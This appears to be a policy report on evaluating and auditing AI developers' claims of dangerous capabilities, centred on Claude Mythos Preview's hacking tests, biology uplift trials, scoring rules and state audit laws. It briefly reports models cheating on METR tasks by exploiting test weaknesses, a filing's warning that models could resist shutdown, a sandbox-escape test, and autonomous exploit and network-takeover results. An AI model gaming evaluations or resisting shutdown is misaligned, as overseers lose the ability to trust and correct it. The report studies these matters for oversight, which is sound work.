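| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Worldwide demand for access | No public sales; a quarrel over who had access |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A public launch with a formidable name | 18 days offline, for which the warnings may bear little blame |
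| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | More weight in the debate on national rules | Paused work; limits on the model's hacking abilities |

Such cases can prove little about whether a company is sincere. Nobody has measured how often sincere or calculating companies would restrict a model like Mythos Preview, but if the figures were 80% and 60%, an undecided observer who saw one restriction should become only 57% confident that the company was sincere. Five such events would raise that to 81% if they were independent, but they aren't, because they come from two companies whose leaders and policies stayed much the same throughout. If the observer swapped the two percentages, the same five events would leave her 81% confident that the companies were calculating.

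The cases are also a skewed sample. Because announcing was voluntary, they exclude developers that found a danger and kept quiet, as well as those that considered making an alarming statement but decided the evidence was too thin. A reporting law would make both groups write something down, so voluntary warnings are a poor guide to how much overstatement a law would produce.

The most informative comparison may be between one company's statements about the same model before and after its interests changed. Anthropic's alarming description of Mythos brought it customers in April, but in June the same description was a reason for the government to keep the model offline. If the description had been only a sales pitch, Anthropic would probably have toned it down. It did argue that Fable 5, with its filters, gave attackers nothing special. But in the same post, on the day the controls ended,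 it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This is mild evidence that Anthropic believed its April description. A sceptic could fairly reply that by 30 June the company had permission to relaunch and an expensive model to sell.

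## Testing whether a claimed capability is real

Outsiders can often test whether a company's warning was justified, even though they may never learn why the company issued it. Testing is easier for hacking than for biology.

### Five steps for checking a claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model "can break into web browsers". An independent evaluator would take these steps, in this order:

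1. Restate the claim as a task with a measurable result, such as making one version of one browser run a program of the attacker's choice, and define success before seeing any results.
2. Fix the baselines: what people can do with ordinary tools, what earlier models can do, and what cheap models that anyone can download can do.
3. Run every model many times with comparable elicitation, including similar numbers of attempts and computing budgets.
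4. Vary the conditions, for example by removing the easiest targets or switching on defences.
5. Report the failures as well as the successes, and the range of true success rates that would fit the results.

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of hacking tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% through better elicitation. A developer that gave its new model every aid and its old model none could report a large improvement even if the two were equally capable.

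### The Firefox test, with and without two bugs

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, is a good case to study because Anthropic published a lot of detail and several outsiders ran their own tests.

The most quoted number comes from a test on Firefox 147, an old version of the browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in it, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash that these flaws cause and asked it to turn one into an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw. The exploit had to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model had five attempts per category, 250 in all. A model got full marks for running its own code and half marks for partial control.

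*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own researchers, reports 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred.

Critics replied that the figure drops to 4.4% without two bugs that Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic's document supports the substance of this criticism. It says that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. The percentages are in its charts, which *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary, reads as follows.

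| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full exploit, two bugs removed | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | About 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

The readings for all bugs match the counts in Anthropic's post, since 181 of 250 is 72.4% and 210 of 250 is 84%. The post gives no count for the 4.4%, but it would be exactly 11 of 250 attempts.

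The phrase "already fixed" is misleading, though, because Mozilla had fixed every bug in the test. These two bugs differed from the rest because they were the easiest to exploit. Without them, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control in 85% of attempts, but it rarely produced a full exploit. Across both versions of the test, it turned four different bugs into full exploits, while Opus 4.6 did so with one, unreliably.

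Both percentages are correct. The 72.4% better indicates whether the model would get an exploit out of this set of crashes, because an attacker needs only one good bug. The 4.4% better indicates how it would do on a set with no easy bugs. A developer that published only the higher number would make the skill look more general than it is, and a critic who quotes only the lower one hides the fact that the older models did much worse on the same material.

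The number of attempts also makes the result look more certain than it is. With 250 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval around 72.4% runs from about 67% to 78%, but that range only covers what would happen if Anthropic repeated the test on the same bugs. For predicting results on another browser, the effective sample size is closer to four, the number of bugs, than to 250.

Anthropic had also removed the browser's process sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer, and some other defences. The test therefore doesn't show that the model could take over a computer through an ordinary copy of Firefox. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also exploited flaws in every major browser, and that in one case they worked with it to build a web page that attacks the visitor's operating system. They withheld the details because nobody had fixed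 the flaws yet.

A harder test, ExploitBench, followed in May. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and left V8's own sandbox switched on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model did this with the standard set-up, though one did it for two flaws with a private set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

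The score of 21 out of 41 counts every flaw for which at least one of six attempts succeeded. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in six about 88% of the time, so the score is not the success rate of a single attack. The comparison with other models still holds, because they also had six attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's claim of a leap in writing exploits therefore looks sound, although the size of the leap is uncertain.

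### Whether cheap models found the same flaws

Finding a flaw is a separate skill from exploiting it, and the evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. The best-known objection is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, who works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. He gave eight cheap models, most of them open, the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

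But Fort had pointed the models to the relevant code by isolating the one function that contained each flaw and explaining what it did. In his OpenBSD prompt, he told the models to consider how certain comparisons behave when a counter wraps around. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that this behavior is central to the flaw. Fort says plainly that his experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own, but many people who cited him left that out.

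Anthropic essentially asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in the program. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another company that sells security tools, tested three leading models and two open ones under intermediate conditions.

| Test | What each model received | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A whole program, with a different file as each run's focus | Found, in about 1,000 runs | Found and exploited |
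| Semgrep, five models | The right file, eight runs per model | No complete answer | No complete answer |
| Semgrep, five models | The right function, eight runs per model | A few complete answers | Three leading models saw the kind of flaw every time |
| AISLE, eight models | The right function, with hints | One complete answer, one partial | All eight found it |

The models did better as the testers did more of the searching for them. Fort argues that a well-designed system around a model would isolate the relevant code, and that defenders can afford to run cheap models on everything. He also argues that the system matters more than the model. According to the penetration tester, AISLE later used such a system to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but hasn't claimed to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

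At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that flags everything will catch every real flaw, so detection alone doesn't show that it can tell flawed code from sound code. If the models flagged sound functions at the same rate in a program with 1,000 functions, two of them flawed, they would flag both flawed functions and about 665 sound ones.

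Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the burden of such errors. A few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop". They took seconds to produce but a lot of skilled work to check. An agency that receives capability reports could have the same problem.

Semgrep's results don't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, either. Eight failures in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000 in total, and says the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. Nobody can tell from eight runs what a cheaper model would find in 1,000. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and its cheap rivals the same whole programs, search software and dollar budget, then count both real flaws and false alarms.

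Results from actual use have the same weakness. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, and the penetration tester attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of free use at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. But other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

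Epoch AI concludes that AI models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview is probably better because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This helps defenders who have to check each report, but it is a smaller advantage than the announcement suggested.

### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a long series of attack steps. The test used a simulated corporate network AISI had built, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus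 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never took over the whole network.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

The April result supports the claim that the model could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human help, once someone had given it access. With ten attempts, its true success rate could have been from about 7% to 65%. The May result supports the same claim more strongly, with a range of about 26% to 88%. The May result is weaker evidence that the newer version was better, because two equally able versions would still differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. However, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

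As AISI acknowledges, neither result shows that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run company. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The two results also show why a report has to name the exact version of a model. Epoch AI says that people who called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at tests of an early version, and that Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Those critics had read the results correctly, but customers never got the version that was tested.

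### Novices in a laboratory

A test of a model working alone doesn't measure uplift. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This account has no comparison group and no count of the overnight attempts that failed. Engineers at an AI company also aren't typical novices.

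In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Their tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

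Those percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to about 6 in favour of AI, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The interval around that estimate runs from about 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

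The contrast with written tests is large. In Anthropic's small trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored more than twice as high on a written plan as people with only the internet. The two trials had different participants and tasks, so they don't measure the same thing, but they used models of about the same age. One likely reason for the gap is that a novice with an excellent plan can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong.

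Merrow's volunteers also wrote plans. If the larger trial confirms the gain of 20 percentage points, Merrow will have shown that its model helps people write better plans, and it should report that instead of "substantial help with a biological weapon".

But a developer shouldn't cite the laboratory trial as proof that models are harmless. So few people finished in either group that the trial would have needed about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling in the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The models were also more than a year old by October 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial of newer ones appears to be public.

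### How a scoring choice can enlarge a claim

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time skilled people would need. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task.

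An invented example shows how the same attempts can produce such different answers. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly 40 times, fails 30 times and cheats 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Suppose the rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, whichever rule the evaluator uses. The model then succeeds half the time on tasks of 10, 33 or 80 hours, respectively.

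There is a case for each rule. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about attacks might count it as success, because an attacker can still do harm by a route the defender didn't intend to leave open. A developer that wanted to alarm officials could report "more than 270 hours", and one that wanted to reassure them could report "11 hours". Both statements would be true, though the larger number is about 25 times the smaller. METR described its June estimates as not robust, and it had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

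Mythos Preview's results on ExploitGym depend on how successes are counted. The benchmark uses 898 security flaws that have since been fixed, and each task requires a model to exploit one particular flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times under that rule, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. If exploiting any flaw counts, the totals rise to 226 and 36. The looser rule raises Mythos Preview's score by 44%, but reduces it from about ten times Opus 4.6's score to about six times. A developer could therefore choose the looser rule to make its model look more powerful, or the stricter rule to make its progress look faster.

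The success rate also depends on the denominator. The 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks, but the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. Epoch AI therefore divides by 65% of the tasks, which gives 27%. An official who receives a single percentage should ask what it is a percentage of, and what it would be under other reasonable counting rules.

### Results that don't support the conclusion

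Critics complained in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports often failed to support their conclusions. Most of these complaints concerned safety claims. OpenAI, for instance, said its o3 model was only "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, although the model had equalled or beaten human experts on several tests. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed its conclusion. Critics also objected that companies' weak elicitation made their models look less capable than they were.

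If anything, these complaints suggest that developers understated danger that year, and they are no evidence that developers exaggerate it. But a report of danger can have the same gap between result and conclusion. A developer can publish a high score and call the model a threat to critical infrastructure without explaining how the score supports that claim. An official can ask the same questions about either kind of report: which result decided the matter, what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and how an older or cheaper model did on the same test. If the developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, the official can ask what test would rule it out.

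Anthropic's publications on Mythos Preview answer some of these questions. They include the repeat test without the two easy bugs. They also disclose that the model could not attack Linux remotely after several thousand scans, and that in one outside test it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. But the Firefox test has no human baseline, so readers can't tell how well a skilled person would have done with the same 50 crash categories and tools.

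### When a test finds nothing

An evaluator's failure to reproduce a dangerous capability does not show that the developer made it up. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial site's control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. It also expected the model to do better with more computing power. By the middle of May, a newer version had completed the simulation, so an official who had marked the claim as refuted in April would have been wrong.

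Once a model has solved every problem in a test, the test can't show whether later models are better. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems. AISI has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time. Models may also have seen the answers to older tests. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting them. Anthropic was still using the Firefox 147 test in September 2026, months after Mozilla had fixed the bugs, and newer models may have read about them.

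Baselines also become outdated. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. A reported claim that no freely available model can do something may therefore be wrong within half a year, even if it was accurate when the developer filed it.

The best evidence may also be too dangerous to publish. Over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April were still open to attack, so Carlini and colleagues described them only in general terms. They also published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the files containing the details. When Anthropic releases a file, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the file existed in April. Until then, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can tell from the hash what the file contains or whether it is empty.

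Carlini and colleagues also hired security professionals, who reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. From this, the researchers estimated that the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws. The estimate assumes that the 198 reports resemble the rest, which is doubtful because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first.

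The strongest evidence for a claimed biological capability may have to stay secret permanently. A software flaw usually becomes safe to discuss once most users have installed the fix, but no comparable fix makes it safe to publish instructions for making a pathogen.

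## Auditing reports for strategic overstatement

Suppose Merrow tells the government that its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and a later trial of 400 people finds no help. The claim was too strong, but Merrow may have misread a small trial of its own, or filed the report out of caution or fear of a fine. An auditor can conclude that Merrow exaggerated for advantage only if she has evidence of what it believed when it filed and what it hoped to gain. She can look for that evidence in the company's behavior, its statements to other people and its internal files.

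### Whether the developer acts on its own warning

A company that believes its model could help someone start an epidemic should protect the model's weights and limit who can use it. If Merrow reports such a model on Monday and offers it for download on Thursday, it either doubts the report or is being reckless. The auditor can compare Merrow's access lists, security spending and release dates with the precautions Merrow's own policy requires for such a danger.

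A mismatch may be innocent, because the report and the product can concern different versions. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after calling it "Critical", but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Companies also make honest mistakes about releases. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may misjudge which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The auditor should therefore establish which version the report describes, then find out who approved the release. An unrestricted release is more suspicious if the executive who approved it also signed the warning than if it was approved by a sales manager who never saw the warning.

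### What it tells investors, customers and courts

A developer might tell an agency that its model can take over company networks, then tell a customer, an insurer or a court that such an attack is far-fetched. If both statements concern the same model at the same time, at least one misrepresents what the developer believes.

Anthropic's share-offering filing is good for this kind of comparison. The company made it public on 26 October 2026 on Form S-1, in which a business describes itself and its risks before first selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of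 risks*.

Such general warnings are hard to compare with a capability report. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A warning in the filing that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it doesn't specify which model or how much it would help.

Statements about the pace of progress are easier to compare. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in six to 12 months AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents, according to Boston 25 News. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its own research comes from "lagging indicators", and that it has limited ability to forecast or measure its models' progress, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns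 of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. The two statements are compatible, since someone who can't forecast well may still reasonably warn that something could happen within a year. An auditor would ask what evidence supported "six to 12 months" and whether the company's internal estimates were as uncertain as the filing implies.

Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's S-1 filing plays the danger up or down. Reuters, reporting on a September draft, said that few companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because Reuters compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while thezvi compared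 it with Anthropic's usual warnings.

Securities law can also explain differences between a prospectus and a report. A company that has warned of a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true, so lawyers have reason to list even remote risks. An alarming prospectus is therefore weak support for an alarming capability report. Securities law also restricts what a company says during an offering, and Anthropic cited these restrictions when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A prospectus can also omit information given elsewhere without contradicting it. For example, the September draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

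Auditors can also compare a developer's report with other companies' filings, because an investor or supplier might describe a model's abilities differently from its developer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that 999 filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) named Anthropic from 1 January to 17 July 2026, and that other companies made all of them. Many probably mention Anthropic only in passing.

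### Whether reports cluster around votes, funding rounds or rivals' launches

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering. Days later it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) discusses the two events together and notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".

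Reports often fall close to votes, funding rounds or rival launches by chance. Suppose an auditor lists 12 such events in a year and treats any report filed within a week before or after one as suspicious. If the resulting 15-day windows don't overlap, they cover 180 days, or about half the year. A developer that filed eight reports on random dates would have about a 14% chance of filing at least six of them inside a window. Developers also tend to file reports just before their own launches, because that is when they finish testing.

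The delay between a result and its filing is more informative. If Merrow normally files two days after a trial ends but holds one alarming result for six weeks, until the eve of a committee vote, the auditor should ask why. Merrow might have spent those weeks checking the result, but then it would have records of the work. A fixed deadline makes it harder to delay a report for political effect. Illinois, for example, will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred.

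### Whether the developer left out unfavourable tests

Computing logs, payments to volunteers and ethics approvals would reveal trials that Merrow didn't mention. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers document their safety evaluations with the underlying code and data, and share evidence of dangerous capabilities with independent experts and other participating developers. A rival would have the skill and motive to challenge an exaggerated claim, though it might also challenge a true one that threatened its business.

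Some omissions are innocent. Software crashes, volunteers drop out, and a company required to give only a "short and plain statement" may not list every trial. The auditor should ask whether Merrow set its rules for excluding trials before it saw the results. Suppose Merrow ran six trials, three alarming and three reassuring, and discarded the three reassuring ones for technical faults. If the faults were unrelated to the results, the chance of discarding exactly those three would be 1 in 20. That is a good reason to inspect the faults, but it doesn't prove that Merrow invented them.

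### What internal records and staff reveal

The auditor can compare the confidence in the report with what the people who ran the trial wrote to each other beforehand. If they put the chance of real uplift at 25% and the report implies near certainty, she should trace who changed the wording and why. A message from the head of policy asking for stronger language before a hearing would be some of the best evidence of strategic overstatement. But a manager who overrules a doubtful colleague may sincerely think the colleague is wrong.

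Under federal guidance of October 2026, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and, after an incident, reconstruct what their agents did. Such records would help an auditor, but Hoefer notes that a candid account of a failure can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Cautious companies may therefore write less down, so missing records are weak evidence of deceit.

When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). This suggests that some employees really are afraid, but general alarm doesn't show whether a particular claim is sound. The auditor would learn more by privately asking everyone who worked on Merrow's trial how likely its finding is to be sound, before they learn the result of the larger trial.

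### Whether it asks for rules that spare itself

A developer that wants to use alarm against its rivals will usually favour a particular rule, and the auditor can work out which companies that rule would hurt. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to win rules that would disadvantage competitors, especially those that offer open models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of resisting binding rules while publicly supporting oversight. A company could do both, but neither accusation shows that Anthropic inflated a capability report. The auditor needs evidence that links the report to the lobbying, such as a lobbying paper that cites the disputed claim.

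Developers may have an innocent reason for recommending precautions they already take, which is that they know them best and believe they work. A company's support for a costly rule on itself also counts in its favour. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry lobbying against Illinois's audit law, even though the law requires the largest developers to pay for annual audits. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but the law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, so it gives large companies little advantage over a company like Merrow.

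### Scoring a developer's stated probabilities

An agency could also ask developers to state how likely each claim is to be true, then keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if an independent check confirms the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Merrow states 90% for a hacking claim that testers confirm and 80% for a biological claim that they don't:

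[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.01 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.325

A perfect score is zero. A developer that always said 50% would get 0.25, so Merrow did worse than it would have by admitting complete ignorance. If it had stated 30% for the biological claim, it would have scored 0.05.

Like the squared-error payment among the economic models, this score rewards honesty. If Merrow believes the probability is q but states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Its statement affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q, so Merrow does best by stating what it believes. It also has to give a number, because the phrase "cannot rule out" can't be scored.

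But a benefit from outside the scheme can outweigh the score, as when a $3 million benefit led Merrow to claim 40% instead of 25%. In general, if the agency charges K times the squared error and the benefit rises steadily from zero to V as the claim goes from 0 to 100%, the most profitable claim is q + V/(2K), capped at 100%. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. If publicising an alarming report raised the value of a $1 trillion developer by 0.01%, its shareholders would gain $100 million. With q at 25% and K at $10 million, the formula gives 525%, so the developer would claim 100%. To limit the exaggeration to five percentage points, the agency would need to set K at $1 billion.

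A developer can also improve its average by adding easy claims. If Merrow added eight reports of well-known abilities, gave each a 99% probability, and testers confirmed them all, its average score would fall from 0.325 to about 0.065. The agency can prevent this by choosing which claims to score, but it can't do much about biological claims that take years to check or may never be safe to check fully.

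### Why a low hit rate proves little

Officials may be tempted to judge a developer by how many of its reports turn out to be substantiated. Suppose independent checks normally confirm 30% of honest reports. An honest developer with eight reports then has this chance of one confirmation or none:

0.7⁸ + 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.058 + 0.198 ≈ 26%

If 15 honest developers each filed eight reports, about four of them would have records this poor.

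A record of one confirmation or none is still some evidence of exaggeration. If each report from an exaggerating developer has only a 10% chance of being confirmed, the developer has an 81% chance of such a record. An auditor who sees it after starting with a 20% suspicion should raise that to about 44%, but would still think the developer was more likely honest than not.

A test that wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of honest developers and caught at least 80% of exaggerating ones would need 28 reports from each developer, and would flag anyone with four or fewer confirmed. At four reports a year, collecting them would take seven years. The 30% confirmation rate assumed for honest developers is also invented, and the true rate would depend on the law. If the law required developers to report every danger they couldn't rule out, even the most scrupulous company would have a low share of its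 reports confirmed.

### Random and targeted audits

Thorough audits are expensive, so an agency has to choose which reports to examine. Suppose it receives 60 reports a year, 12 of them overstated, and can audit 10. If it picks the 10 at random, they will include two overstated reports on average. If the behavioural checks flag 20 reports, eight of them overstated, and the agency picks its 10 at random from those 20, they will include four on average.

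Targeting suspicious reports finds more overstatement, but developers will learn what attracts attention. A company that files promptly, lists a comparison group and avoids the week of a vote might exaggerate without facing an audit. Targeting also falls hardest on developers with startling but true results. And an agency that audits only suspicious reports can't tell how common overstatement is among the rest. Random audits can give a rough estimate. If two of 10 randomly chosen reports proved overstated, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share would run from about 3% to 56%.

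A mixture of targeted and random audits is probably best. With six targeted audits and four random ones from the remaining reports, the agency would examine about three overstated reports, and an unflagged report would still face about a 7% chance of an audit. If auditors recognised overstatement 80% of the time, deterring a developer that stood to gain $3 million from it would take a penalty of about $48 million, far more than the state laws allow.

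### Who has authority to investigate

No existing law gives an auditor the job of running all these checks, but several laws and voluntary arrangements permit parts of them.

| Law or arrangement | What it provides | Overstated safety | Overstated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Covered | Covered if the claim concerns catastrophic risk |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | A ban on misleading statements, but no independent audit | Covered | Covered, with the same limit |
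| California SB 813 | Outside organisations that assess compliance with state law | Probably covered | Possibly covered, through SB 53's ban |
| California AB 1405 | A registry and standards for AI auditors | No audit of its own | No audit of its own |
| Embedded evaluators | Access on terms the company accepts | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
| Illinois whistleblower protection | Protection for good-faith disclosures of violations | Covered | Covered if the claim breaks the ban |
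| Federal Trade Commission | Action against deceptive business practices | Covered | Public sales claims, perhaps |
| Federal false-statement law | Prosecution for knowing falsehoods to federal agencies | Covered | Covered |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to requiring a full audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

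The audit covers compliance with the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like California's ban, this one applies to false alarms as well as false reassurance, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Misleading statements and missing audits can both lead to fines, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the attorney general enforces the penalties, which are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

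An auditor could still miss an exaggerated report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the audits check a company against its own standards. If Merrow's policy allowed it to declare a danger whenever it couldn't rule one out, an unfounded declaration would comply. The act doesn't require auditors to repeat capability tests. Incident reports are covered in a different section, outside the audit's stated scope, though an auditor can examine how the developer identifies incidents. Yet Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute only if it also requires audits of incident reporting.

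New York's law contains a similar ban, according to Wilson Sonsini, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluations and audits. According to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, AB 1405 then defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law already required. If the final version kept that definition, it will improve audits that other laws require but won't require one for capability reports.

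Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could watch tests as they happen and notice which ones a report leaves out. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to host them regardless of what its rivals do. A voluntary arrangement gives officials no automatic right to the evaluators' notes, so the agreement would have to allow evaluators to correct a misleading report, including one that overstates the model's dangers.

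An employee may be the only person who knows why a report changed. Illinois's law prohibits retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and a misleading claim of catastrophic risk would be a violation. The act's internal reporting channels are for "covered employees", who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Merrow's scientists would probably qualify, but an assistant to its head of policy might not.

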